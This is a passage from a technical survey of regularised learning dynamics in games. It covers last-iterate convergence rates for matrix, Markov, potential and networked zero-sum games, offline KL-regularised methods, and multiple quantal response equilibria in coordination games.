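Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed this restriction by replacing the entropy regulariser with the log barrier. The log barrier keeps the size of each step bounded in every round, whereas entropy bounds it only on average. Their τ falls like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm, and η like t^(−3/4). With high probability, the gap then stays within about t^(−1/4) at every round, and the players don't need to synchronise.

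The bound with the improved exponent grows quickly with the number of actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) works through the proof and finds a bound of order d²t^(−1/4) for d actions per player, compared with √d t^(−1/8) for the 2023 method. With ten actions per player, and ignoring logarithms, the newer bound becomes smaller only after 10¹² rounds. In 2025, Cai and colleagues had obtained a bound of order d^(1/5)t^(−1/5) using the construction in which each player plays its running average, and that bound stays smaller than the t^(−1/4) bound for far longer. These comparisons are between proven bounds, and the algorithms themselves may rank differently.

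### When players see each other's actions

The lower bound assumes that players cannot see each other's actions. In self-play on one computer, both players can record them, and in preference learning the system picks both options it asks people to compare. A player who sees both actions can estimate the payoff table even when the opponent mixes evenly.

The players must still play well in every round, which limits how much they can explore. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious method, solving the estimated game and mixing in uniform play with probability p, converges at a rate of only √d t^(−1/4). A pair of actions that neither player would otherwise choose comes up with probability p²/d², so its estimated payoff has an error of about d/(p√t), while the exploration itself adds a loss of about p.

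Dropping actions that look bad, a standard method for one-player problems, can fail in games. In one example, the rows of the row player's loss matrix are (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, −ε) and (0, ε, 0), with a small unknown ε. To judge the pair in which both players choose their third action, they must learn ε, which they see only when one plays its second action and the other plays its third. Those pairs have a gap of 1 + ε, so a method that discards them early never learns ε.

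Hait and colleagues instead estimate the table over periods of doubling length and, at the start of each period, solve the estimated game with a log barrier. The barrier keeps some probability on every action. The gap falls like d²/√t at every round. In their experiments on a security game, their method beat both the naive mixing method and earlier methods that ignore the opponent's actions.

Zhang improved the bound to √(d/t), which no method can beat by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. Each player learns an auxiliary policy with a form of multiplicative weights, but plays a running average of its auxiliary policies mixed with a policy from an earlier phase. If the auxiliary policy favours an action that the played policy rarely takes, that action's estimates are noisy, so a correction factor in the update lowers its weight.

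The constants are large. With two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the first phase lasts at least 3.9 million rounds at 90% confidence and lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1.

### Markov games along one trajectory

In a Markov game, a player replaces the reward r in its estimate with r + γV(s′), where V is its current value estimate and s′ is the next state. The player learns about a state only when play reaches it, so the last-iterate results for Markov games all assume that play keeps returning to every state.

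Cai and colleagues state this as a hitting-time assumption, under which the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite L for every pair of stationary policies. Many natural games violate it. In the earlier example with states X and Y, play reaches Y only if both players choose their second actions in X, so a player that always chose its first action there would keep play out of Y forever, even if the game restarted at X each time it ended.

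Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, avoid importance weights altogether. Each player keeps a table q of estimated Q-values and repeats three steps:

1. Move the policy in every state a small step β towards the softmax of q at temperature τ.
2. Sample an action from the new policy and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
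3. Move q(s, a) a larger step α towards r + γv(s′), for the current state and chosen action only.

Each player keeps its values v fixed during a long inner loop, then sets v(s) to the average of its q(s, ·) under its own policy. This is a smoothed best-response method rather than multiplicative weights, but it has the same fixed point in a matrix game, the QRE. Because each player computes its own v, the two players' values may not sum to zero during learning, and the game in each state is then not quite zero-sum. Chen and colleagues show that this mismatch shrinks by a factor of γ per pass, apart from the error in q.

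The players provably need on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 1/ε in a matrix game, to bring the gap down to ε plus a bias that depends on τ. Removing the bias is harder because the softmax can play some actions very rarely. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the method's proved minimum probability in a matrix game is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a player might try an action once in 500 million rounds. The number of samples needed for a small Nash gap is then exponential in 1/ε. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by mixing the softmax with the uniform policy, giving the uniform policy weight τ. This raises the minimum probability in the example to about 0.05 and reduces the number of samples to a polynomial of order ε^(−8), for both matrix and Markov games.

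The method of Cai and colleagues for Markov games stays closer to the regularised update. Whenever play visits a state, the method runs their matrix-game algorithm there with r + γV(s′) as the feedback, and moves V(s) slowly towards the same quantity. The value update contains no entropy terms, so the players don't need to communicate. Cen and colleagues had left open whether such an update could converge. It converges here because the temperature falls during the run, which removes the mismatch between regularised policies and unregularised values.

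The guarantee holds at every round with high probability, but the bound on the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0, with a constant that grows like L^(2+1/ν). At ν = 1, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. A smaller ν improves the exponent slightly but makes the constant much larger. At ν = 0.1, the constant grows like L¹².

For games that do not satisfy the hitting-time assumption, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker property, which they call path convergence. The gap, computed with equilibrium Q-values for the future and averaged over the states visited during play, falls like t^(−1/10). Play is then close to equilibrium in most rounds, but the theorem gives no guarantee for states that are seldom visited.

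### ARTD: separating value estimates from targets

The 2023 method uses its value estimate for two purposes. The estimate averages noisy samples, which calls for frequent updates, and it defines the matrix game to be solved in each state, which calls for slow ones. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) introduced Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD), which keeps a separate table for each purpose. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard technique of learning a value from a reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

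The table w holds the values that define the games, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A second table z is a fast moving average of the samples Y = (1−γ)r + γw(s′) observed in each state. Both players see the same states and can work out the same rewards, so they compute identical tables without communicating.

ARTD divides the run into stretches called covers, each of which ends once every state has been sampled at least once. During a cover, w and the temperature τ stay fixed. Otherwise the game in a rarely visited state could change many times between two visits, leaving the policy there out of date.

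*Policy updates.* At each visit, the player forms an importance-weighted estimate from Y − w(s), scaled by the range of that difference. It then takes a mirror descent step with a log barrier and an exploration floor. Subtracting w(s) makes the numbers smaller without changing the comparison between actions.

*Bounded value corrections.* At the end of a cover, each entry of w moves towards z:

w(s) ← w(s) + β · clip(z(s) − w(s)),

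where clip cuts the difference off at ±τ. No value moves by more than βτ, even if it is badly wrong, so the policies can keep up.

The players also lower the temperature τ at the end of each cover, by a fraction proportional to βτ/max(τ, D), where D is the largest difference between z and w. A large value error therefore slows the decrease. If τ = 0.1 and D = 0.5, τ falls at a fifth of its full speed. A value with a large error moves by βτ towards its target, while the target moves by at most γβτ, so the error shrinks by at least (1−γ)βτ per cover. If τ fell too fast, the values would not have time to become as accurate as the lower τ requires.

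The rate follows from counting covers. Once τ is small, β is proportional to τ⁴, so the number of covers needed to reach a temperature τ grows like τ^(−4). Under the hitting-time assumption a cover lasts on the order of L + 1 rounds, up to logarithms. The temperature therefore falls like t^(−1/4), and the gap is at most proportional to it. In full, with logarithms omitted, the bound is

(|A|+|B|)(L+1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4) (t+1)^(1/4)),

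at every round with high probability. The players don't need to know L or the length of the run. Since a matrix game is a Markov game with one state, the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues applies, and the exponent can't be improved for guarantees of this kind.

Zhang's comparison of bandit-feedback results also includes the optimistic gradient method of Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors, which requires coordinated updates and a known bound on the hitting time.

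| Method | Guarantee | Gap after t samples | Extra samples to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and co-authors | final policies, high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Chen and colleagues | final policies, on average | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Cai and colleagues | every round, high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | more than 512 times |
| Zhang (ARTD) | every round, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

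As with the earlier theorems, the proved constants are far from practical. ARTD starts at τ = 512(1−γ), and all its step sizes contain a constant c that the theorem only requires to be small enough. With c = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and two actions per player, τ would take more than 90 million covers to fall from 51.2 to 1, even though the scaled payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The best known rate for independent learners in Markov games comes from mirror descent with a log barrier, not from entropy and multiplicative weights. No one has proved that entropy must do worse. In matrix games, entropy achieves a rate of t^(−1/4) when the players know the length of the run.

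### Learning from logged play

Sometimes the players must learn only from a log of past games. If a rare action's few recorded results happened to be good, a learner would overestimate and favour it, and could not collect new data to correct the mistake. The usual remedy is explicit pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of actions the log covers poorly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, replace the entropy term with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, like the one that keeps a language model close to its pre-trained version during training on human feedback. Their method, ROSE, works backwards from the last round of a finite-horizon game. In each round it fits Q-values to the logged rewards plus the estimated next-round values, then solves the KL-regularised game in each state. Each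 player's policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Q/τ), so an action that the reference policy almost never takes needs a much higher Q-value than the others to be played often.

However, a large enough overestimate can outweigh a low reference probability. For example, an action with reference probability 0.001 whose value is overestimated by 3 relative to an equally good alternative gets probability 0.29 at τ = 0.5. The reference policy protects the learner only if it puts most of its probability on actions that appear in the logged data and τ is not too low.

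With n logged games, ROSE has a duality gap of order 1/n, whereas earlier methods for such games had a gap of order 1/√n. The case of one player with two actions shows why. A policy's shortfall in regularised value is τ times its KL divergence from the optimal regularised policy. If the estimated difference in value between the actions is off by δ, the log-odds are off by δ/τ, and the shortfall is at most about δ²/(8τ). Since δ shrinks like 1/√n, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n.

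This gap is measured in the regularised game. For the learned policies to approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game, τ must fall as n grows. If the estimation loss scales like 1/(τn) and the bias like τ, the best choice is τ ≈ 1/√n, and their sum is again of order 1/√n. The fast rate therefore mainly helps a designer who wants to stay near the reference policy anyway.

The log must also include more than equilibrium play. Chen and colleagues assume that it contains enough data on what happens when either player deviates while the other follows its equilibrium policy. This is the weakest condition known to suffice in the worst case, but a log of two strong players who rarely experiment may not meet it.

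Solving the regularised game exactly in every state takes a lot of computation, so the practical version, SOS-MD, instead runs T iterations of regularised mirror descent against the fitted Q-values. Its latest policies keep the 1/n rate with an extra error of order 1/√T. Running more iterations requires more computation but no new games.

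## Potential games and networked zero-sum games

The convergence proofs so far rely on one player's gain being the other's loss, which makes their payoff terms cancel. Most games with more players, or with partly shared interests, lack this property, and independent learners then have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. Potential games and networked zero-sum games have a different structure that can take its place. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains by deviating. In a networked zero-sum game, many players compete in pairs, and the payoffs of all players sum to zero.

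### One function for every player

A matrix game with any number of players is a potential game if there is a function Φ of the joint action that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff u_i whenever that player alone changes its action:

u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) = Φ(a_i′, a_−i) − Φ(a_i, a_−i),

where a_−i stands for the other players' actions. The same equation then holds for expected payoffs when the players randomise. In a common-interest game, Φ is simply the shared reward.

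Congestion games are the classic example of potential games whose players have different rewards. Suppose three drivers each choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and road B, which always takes 25 minutes. Each driver's payoff is minus their travel time. If the drivers join their chosen roads one at a time, Φ is minus the sum of the travel times they each face on joining.

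| Drivers on road A | Time on A | Time on B | Φ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 | −75 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | −60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | −55 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | – | −60 | 90 |

If all three drivers are on road A and one moves to B, that driver saves 5 minutes and Φ rises by 5. Φ is highest with two drivers on A, and then nobody can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With only one driver on A, the group would spend 5 minutes less in total than in this equilibrium, but each driver on B could then save 5 minutes by switching to A.

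### Why small steps climb the potential

With entropy, the function to watch is the regularised potential

Φ_τ(π) = Φ(π) + τ Σ_i H(π_i).

When one player changes its policy alone, the regularised potential Φ_τ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff plus τ times the entropy of its policy. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022) prove in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* that Φ_τ rises in every round if all players use the regularised multiplicative-weights update with a small enough step size.

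Start with a single player that moves from π to π′ while the others stay put. Let r be its marginal payoffs. The identity that showed why a lone learner's value never falls, with the entropy bonus added to the payoffs, becomes

⟨r − τ log π, π′ − π⟩ = J/η, where J = KL(π′‖π) + KL(π‖π′).

When the exact change in entropy is included, Φ_τ changes by J/η − τKL(π′‖π), which is positive whenever ητ < 1 and the policy changes.

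When all N players move at once, each responds to policies that the others are about to abandon. To measure the damage, change the policies one player at a time. When player i's turn comes, its payoffs differ from the r_i it used, because some of the others have already moved. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no entry differs by more than √J, where J is now the sum of the players' individual terms J_i. Player i's own policy moves by at most √J_i in ℓ1 distance. The total damage is therefore at most √J · Σ_i √J_i, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by √N · J. Hence

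Φ_τ(π′) − Φ_τ(π) ≥ (1/η − √N − τ) J.

Cen and colleagues also prove this inequality with 2Φ_max in place of √N, where Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, so whichever is smaller can be used. In a common-interest game with payoffs between 0 and 1, Φ_max is 1, so adding players beyond the fourth doesn't shrink the permitted step.

### What happens when the steps are too large

Suppose 101 drivers choose between two identical roads, and a road jams if more than half of them use it. Each driver on a jammed road has a loss of 1. If every driver chooses road A with a probability slightly above one half, road B looks better to all of them, and they all shift towards B in the same round. If the step is large, they overshoot, and road A looks better to everyone in the next round.

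Near an even mixture, each round multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − η(τ + 3.98). At τ = 0.1, the swings grow once η exceeds 0.49. At η = 1, the drivers end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37 for each road, and the popular road jams almost every time. With 10,001 drivers, the constant 3.98 becomes 39.9 and the limit on η falls to 0.05. The stable step size therefore shrinks tenfold when the number of players grows a hundredfold, so the √N in the bound reflects a real effect. The step sizes for which Cen and colleagues prove convergence, 0.049 and 0.005, are about a tenth of these limits.

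The players could avoid the problem by switching to their best responses one at a time, which reaches a Nash equilibrium of a potential game in finitely many moves. But then someone has to schedule the moves, which rules out independent learning.

### The theorem for static games

The theorem of Cen and colleagues covers potential games with a single state. It assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that each player receives its exact marginal payoffs, and that all players start from uniform policies. The step size is

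η = 1 / (2(min{√N, 2Φ_max} + τ)).

Define the Nash gap as the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone, and the regularised Nash gap as the same quantity with each player's entropy counted in its payoff. The average regularised gap over the run falls to ε after a number of rounds of order

min{√N, Φ_max} · Φ_max / (τ²ε²).

At this step size, each round raises Φ_τ by at least J/(2η). Since Φ_τ is bounded, the policies must change less and less. The regularised update is a weighted geometric average of the old policy and the softmax best response, with weight ητ on the latter, so a policy that barely changes must already be close to the player's softmax best response. The same argument shows that the gap of the latest policies tends to zero, but gives no rate.

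The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regularised gap doesn't depend on the number of actions. In a common-interest game with four or more players and τ = 0.1, about 340,000 rounds guarantee a gap of 0.1. The bound on this gap falls only like 1/√T after T rounds, much more slowly than the exponential convergence in zero-sum games.

To approach a Nash equilibrium with an average Nash gap of ε, players with |A| actions each set τ = ε/(2 log |A|), and the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴. In a common-interest game with ten actions per player, reaching an average gap of 0.1 takes about 27 million rounds.

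Cen and colleagues tested the update on random potential games with four players and 20 actions each. They used a step size of about 0.25, while the theory for ordinary policy gradient allowed only 0.00625. At τ = 0.01 the players reached the QRE quickly, but their Nash gap stopped falling early because of the entropy bias. At τ = 0.001 they ended much closer to a Nash equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

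A potential game can have several QREs at low temperatures, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players approach. Suppose two players have three actions each and share a reward of 1 if both choose their first action, 0.6 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. From uniform policies, the first action earns 1/3 on average and the others earn 0.4 each. With a small τ, both players learn to avoid their first action and end up earning about 0.6. Neither player then gains by returning to its first action alone, because it would earn almost nothing.

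This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, since players may mix their second and third actions in any proportion. This matters because several of the results without entropy below assume that the fixed points of the update are isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no other. Entropy draws the players towards an even mixture of the two actions, which removes this freedom, and the theorem of Cen and colleagues doesn't require the assumption.

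### Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, Φ tracks long-run values instead of single payoffs. Whenever one player changes its policy, its value from any starting state changes by as much as

Φ(s; π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t), starting from s_0 = s ]

for some function φ of states and joint actions. Markov games in which all players share one reward are the simplest case.

A Markov game need not be a potential game even if each of its states is one. Suppose state Y gives the row player a reward of 1 and the column player a reward of −1 whatever they do, and play moves from state X to Y only if both players choose their second actions in X. Immediate rewards don't depend on actions in either state, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the row player wants to reach Y and the column player wants to avoid it, so they face a zero-sum conflict in X.

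Cen and colleagues left open whether their rates extend to Markov potential games. The main results for these games concern multiplicative weights without entropy regularisation, called independent natural policy gradient in this setting. This rule increases the potential function in potential games, although it spirals away from equilibrium in zero-sum games.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that when each player runs natural policy gradient independently, their joint update is the same as natural policy gradient ascent on the potential function Φ. For small enough step sizes, the last iterate converges to an equilibrium, though the theorem gives no convergence rate.

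Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, add a rate. In the static case with n players, the average Nash gap over K rounds is at most

(2Φ_max/K)(1 + 2√n/(cδ)).

Here c is the smallest total probability that any player gives to its currently best actions in any round, and δ is the smallest difference in payoff between a player's best and next-best actions. With eight players, Φ_max = 1 and c = δ = 0.1, learning takes about 11,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.1. If c is 0.001, it takes about 1.1 million. Nobody knows c or δ in advance, because both depend on the path of learning.

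The Markov version also needs isolated fixed points, and its bound grows with 1/(1−γ)² and with M, the inverse of the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. With γ = 0.9 and M = 10, the bound is about a thousand times larger than in the static case. If δ is positive only in the limit, the 1/K rate still holds, but with an extra constant that depends on how long δ takes to settle.

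Sun and colleagues compared update rules on a random three-player common-interest game. The entropy-regularised rule did well at first but stopped short of an exact Nash equilibrium, while the plain rule kept improving. They also simulated a Markov game in which eight players choose among four facilities and prefer to be where more of the others are. If more than half choose the same facility, the game moves to a "distancing" state with lower rewards. The plain rule, with values estimated from sampled play, converged faster than the other policy-gradient methods. These experiments suggest that entropy isn't needed for stability in potential games, and that it reduces accuracy at a fixed temperature.

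### Many players

Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, ask how the number of rounds grows with the number of players. They compare mirror descent with KL divergence, which is multiplicative weights, and with squared Euclidean distance. To reach an average Nash gap of ε, the proved numbers of rounds are proportional to

- 12√N/(cε²) with KL divergence;
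- 288 Σ_i |A_i|/ε² with Euclidean distance,

with the same remaining factor in both.

With 100 players and ten actions each, the KL bound is 120/(cε²) and the Euclidean bound is 288,000/ε². If the players start from uniform policies and at least one has a single best action, c is at most 0.1, so the KL bound is at most 240 times smaller. If c is below about 0.0004, the Euclidean bound is smaller. The KL result again assumes isolated fixed points, and both results assume exact marginal Q-values. Alatur and colleagues point out that estimating those values from samples is harder to analyse with KL divergence, because it isn't clear that c stays positive.

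### Games that are only approximately potential

In an α-potential game, the change in a player's value may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. If one of the three drivers above takes 12 minutes per car on road A instead of 10, we can adjust Φ for that driver's choice so that the two changes differ by at most 2 minutes. When the drivers' policies maximise Φ, no driver can then save more than 2 minutes by changing policy alone.

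Every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α, so the label is informative only when α is small. In the running zero-sum example, moving around the four cells of the table one player's action at a time changes the deviating players' payoffs by −3, −2, −2 and −3, a total of −10. The changes in any function Φ around the same cycle add up to zero, so on at least one step the change in Φ must differ from the payoff change by at least 2.5. A guarantee that nobody can gain more than 2.5 is useless here, since each player can gain only 0.25 when both mix evenly.

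*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies bandit feedback in this setting, using natural policy gradient with an added KL projection. If the players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average Nash gap after T steps is of order T^(−1/4). If every player updates after each sample, and only in the state just visited, the rate is T^(−2/15). Halving this part of the gap then takes about 180 times as many steps, compared with 16 times at the first rate.

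Both bounds also contain terms that don't shrink with T, which depend on α, on any bias in the value estimates, and on how much one player's action can change the next state. Neither bound contains a coefficient like M, which in earlier results can grow with the number of states. Etesami applies the bounds to congestion games in which the condition of each road or server changes independently of the others.

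KL regularisation also gives fast rates when players learn from logged data. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies one-step games in which players see a random context, act and receive a reward. Each player estimates its rewards from the log, then runs mirror descent with a KL penalty towards a known reference policy. With n logged games, the regularised gap is of order 1/n plus a term that depends on α. The 1/n rate matches that of the zero-sum method ROSE.

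Chen and Zhang's method requires the log to contain deviations from the reference policy, which a designer can check, whereas ROSE requires deviations from an equilibrium, which is unknown until the game is solved.

| Result | Type of game | Feedback | Rounds or samples for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, with entropy | Static potential | Exact | 1/ε² to a QRE, 1/ε⁴ to Nash |
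| Sun and colleagues | Markov potential | Exact | 1/ε, if δ stays positive |
| Alatur and colleagues | Markov potential | Exact | 1/ε² |
| Etesami | Markov α-potential | Bandit | 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε^7.5, plus fixed errors |
| Chen and Zhang, with KL penalty | Static α-potential with contexts | Logged games | 1/ε, plus an error from α |

The first four rows bound the gap averaged over the run, so they don't say how good the final policies are.

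### Zero-sum games on a network

Competition among many players becomes tractable when it splits into two-player games. In a networked zero-sum game (or zero-sum polymatrix game), the players are the nodes of a graph, and each edge is a two-player game. Each player plays one action against all its neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. All players' payoffs must add up to zero for every joint action, although the game on a single edge need not be zero-sum.

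*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) gives the example of a fashion game. Conformists earn 1 for each neighbour who wears the same colour, and rebels earn 1 for each neighbour who wears the other colour. If every edge joins a conformist to a rebel, the two payoffs on each edge sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from each edge payoff makes the game zero-sum.

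The QRE is unique at every positive temperature. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a proof that extends the one for two players. Suppose p and q are both QREs. Taking logarithms and adding up over players gives

τ Σ_i [KL(p_i‖q_i) + KL(q_i‖p_i)] = −Σ_i [u_i(p_i, q_−i) + u_i(q_i, p_−i)],

because the players' payoffs at p, and at q, add up to zero. To see that the right side is also zero, let every player mix p_i and q_i evenly. Payoffs are sums over pairs, so the total payoff is a quarter of the total at p, plus a quarter of the total at q, plus a quarter of the cross terms on the right side. The total and the first two parts are zero, so the cross terms must be zero too, and p equals q.

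The argument requires each player's payoff to be a sum of terms from pairwise interactions, and a zero-sum game with three players need not have this structure. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a third player receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, but that third payoff generally depends jointly on both of the others' actions.

### Why the horizon matters

In a Markov game, the value of the next state is part of the payoff, so the transitions must also preserve the pairwise structure. Park and colleagues show that they do so only if, in each state, either no action affects the next state or only the action of one player does, with that player drawn at random from those linked to every other player.

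Even then, finding a stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon discounted game is PPAD-hard, so theorists expect no efficient algorithm. The hardness holds for some fixed accuracy, with γ = 0.5, if the network contains a triangle or a path of three edges, even for a CCE.

The proof starts from turn-based two-player general-sum games, where the problem is already hard. It adds a third player who has a single action and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Since only one of the original players moves at a time, all payoffs remain pairwise, and the result is a zero-sum game on a triangle. The hardness result covers every connected network except stars, in which the only links are between one central player and each of the others. On a star, Park and colleagues prove that a form of fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium.

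A finite horizon removes the obstacle because one can solve the last round first and work backwards.

### Regularised OMWU on a network

Ma extends the single-loop method for two players to networked games with H rounds. As in that method, each player updates a current policy, which it plays, and an auxiliary policy, but it keeps a separate Q-table for each of its edges. After updating their policies, the players work back from the last round, moving each Q-table a fraction ητ of the way towards the edge's reward plus its share of the next state's value under the new current policies.

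Unlike in the two-player method, the values contain no entropy terms. If they included each player's own entropy, the players' values would sum to more than zero. The target is therefore the agent QRE described earlier, in which each policy is a softmax of ordinary Q-values.

With N players and at most A actions each, Ma allows η up to 1/(16N²H), provided that ητ is at most ½. After t iterations, the Nash gap of the current policies is at most

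C(t + H + 2)^(2H) (1−ητ)^(t/2) + τH log A,

where C doesn't depend on t. Choosing τ = ε/(2H log A) gives a gap of ε after about N²H³ log A/ε iterations, up to constants and logarithms. The dependence on H and ε matches the two-player result, with N² as the price of more players.

Because of the polynomial factor, the bound guarantees the target gap only after about 17 million iterations with three players, two actions, five rounds and ε = 0.1, even if C is only 1. In Ma's experiments on ten random two-state games of this size, the gap levelled off within 2 million iterations at τ = 0.01. Lower temperatures gave smaller final gaps and took proportionally longer.

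The comparison method solved each state's game in turn with an inner loop of OMWU. The two methods reached nearly the same gap after the same total number of policy updates, so the single loop removes the need for an inner solver but does not reduce computation.

Ma's players know all the rewards and transition probabilities and see everyone's policies after every iteration, so they are not independent learners. Ma names learning with unknown transitions and sampled feedback as the next step.

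## General-sum games: several equilibria and hardness results

Outside two-player and networked zero-sum games, a game can have several QREs at low temperatures, and no fast method is likely to find one in every game.

### A game with three equilibria

In the matching game from the first section, both players earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Let p and q be the probabilities with which they choose their first actions. The row player's first action earns q and its second earns 1 − q, so the difference is 2q − 1. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the QRE conditions are

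p = σ((2q − 1)/τ), q = σ((2p − 1)/τ).

Both right-hand sides increase in the other player's probability. If p were larger than q, the first condition would make p smaller than σ((2p − 1)/τ), which is q, a contradiction. So p = q, and every QRE solves

p = σ((2p − 1)/τ).

The even mixture p = ½ is always a solution. The curve on the right has slope 1/(2τ) there. If τ is at least ½, the slope is at most 1 and the curve meets the diagonal only once. If τ is below ½, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at p = ½ and then flattens, so it crosses the diagonal once more on each side of that point.

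| Temperature τ | QREs (probability of the first action) | Payoff at the two outer QREs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | 0.958 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.752 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | – |

The starting policies decide which QRE the learners reach. In log-odds u and v, the regularised update is

u′ = (1−ητ)u + η(2q − 1), v′ = (1−ητ)v + η(2p − 1).

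If p + q starts above 1, u + v and the sum of the two payoff terms are both positive, so u + v stays positive in every later round. With small steps, the difference between the players shrinks to zero, and both end at the upper QRE. If p + q starts below 1, both end at the lower one. At τ = 0.25, players who start at 0.6 and 0.45 finish at 0.979, while players who start at 0.6 and 0.35 finish at 0.021. If a player from the first pair then played against one from the second, they would choose the same action only 4% of the time.

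Raising τ to ½ removes the dependence on the starting point, but the only remaining QRE is the even mixture, which has an expected payoff of 0.5. Any other regulariser that treats the two actions alike has the same problem, because swapping the action labels turns an equilibrium at p into one at 1 − p, so a unique equilibrium must be at ½. To coordinate reliably, the players need something that breaks the symmetry, such as a reference policy that favours one action.

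Unequal payoffs can also leave only one QRE. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperating language-model agents, analyses a version of the game in which matching on the second action pays only 0.7. The number of QREs drops from three to one at a temperature of about 0.261. Just above that temperature, both players choose the better action with probability 0.975 in the remaining QRE, so here a moderate temperature eliminates the worse convention while keeping play close to the better one.

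Entropy can also favour the equilibrium with lower payoffs. Suppose the first action still pays 1 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise, but the second always pays 0.8. Above τ ≈ 0.051 there is again only one QRE. At τ = 0.06, both players almost always choose the safe action and earn about 0.8 instead of 1. This QRE is the one reached by starting from uniform play at large τ and gradually lowering τ, and against an evenly mixing partner the safe action has the higher expected payoff, 0.8 rather than 0.5.

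### Strong entropy in an arbitrary game

The matching game is a potential game, so learners that take small steps converge to some equilibrium. In an arbitrary game they may never converge. Sun and colleagues proved in 2024 that enough entropy regularisation guarantees convergence in any one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, if every player receives its exact marginal payoffs.

In softmax parameters, the update is θ_i′ = (1−ητ)θ_i + ηr_i, where r_i holds player i's marginal payoffs. Let E be the largest difference between θ_i(a) and r_i(a)/τ over all players and actions. When E is zero, the policies form a QRE. If the payoffs stayed fixed, each update would multiply E by 1−ητ. But the other players move too, which changes the payoffs, and the proof bounds that change in four steps:

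1. No parameter moves by more than ητE.
2. No log-probability moves by more than twice that amount, so no probability does either.
3. The probabilities of player i, which has |A_i| actions, therefore change by at most 2ητ|A_i|E in total.
4. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no marginal payoff changes by more than 2ητE Σ|A_i|.

Dividing the last bound by τ gives

E_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ + 2η Σ|A_i|) E_t.

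The factor is below 1 if τ > 2Σ|A_i|, and then the learners converge exponentially to a QRE. (The theorem's stated limit on η is looser than the proof allows, because the proof also needs ητ ≤ 1.)

With three players who have 3, 4 and 5 actions, τ must exceed 24. At the QRE, the log-ratio of the probabilities of a player's two actions is their payoff difference divided by τ. This is then at most 1/24, so no action is more than about 4% likelier than another, and the players reliably converge to nearly uniform play.

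A more careful count relaxes the condition a great deal. The probabilities of a softmax policy change in total by no more than its largest parameter change, so the factor 2|A_i| in steps 2 and 3 is unnecessary. An average of rewards between 0 and 1 also changes by at most half the total change in the probabilities. For n players, these two facts give the condition

τ > (n − 1)/2,

whatever the number of actions. Three players then need τ above 1, at which one action can be up to 2.7 times as likely as another. For two players the threshold is ½, and the matching game has three QREs below it, so nobody can lower the threshold further for two-player games in general.

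These are worst-case results. In a random game whose players had 3, 4 and 5 actions, Sun and colleagues found that τ ≈ 0.1 was enough for exponential convergence, while play did not settle when the entropy term was negligible. They suggest that random rewards are easier than the worst case. Their stated step size, 1/(2(τ − 2Σ|A_i|)), is negative at τ = 0.1, so the runs must have used a different one.

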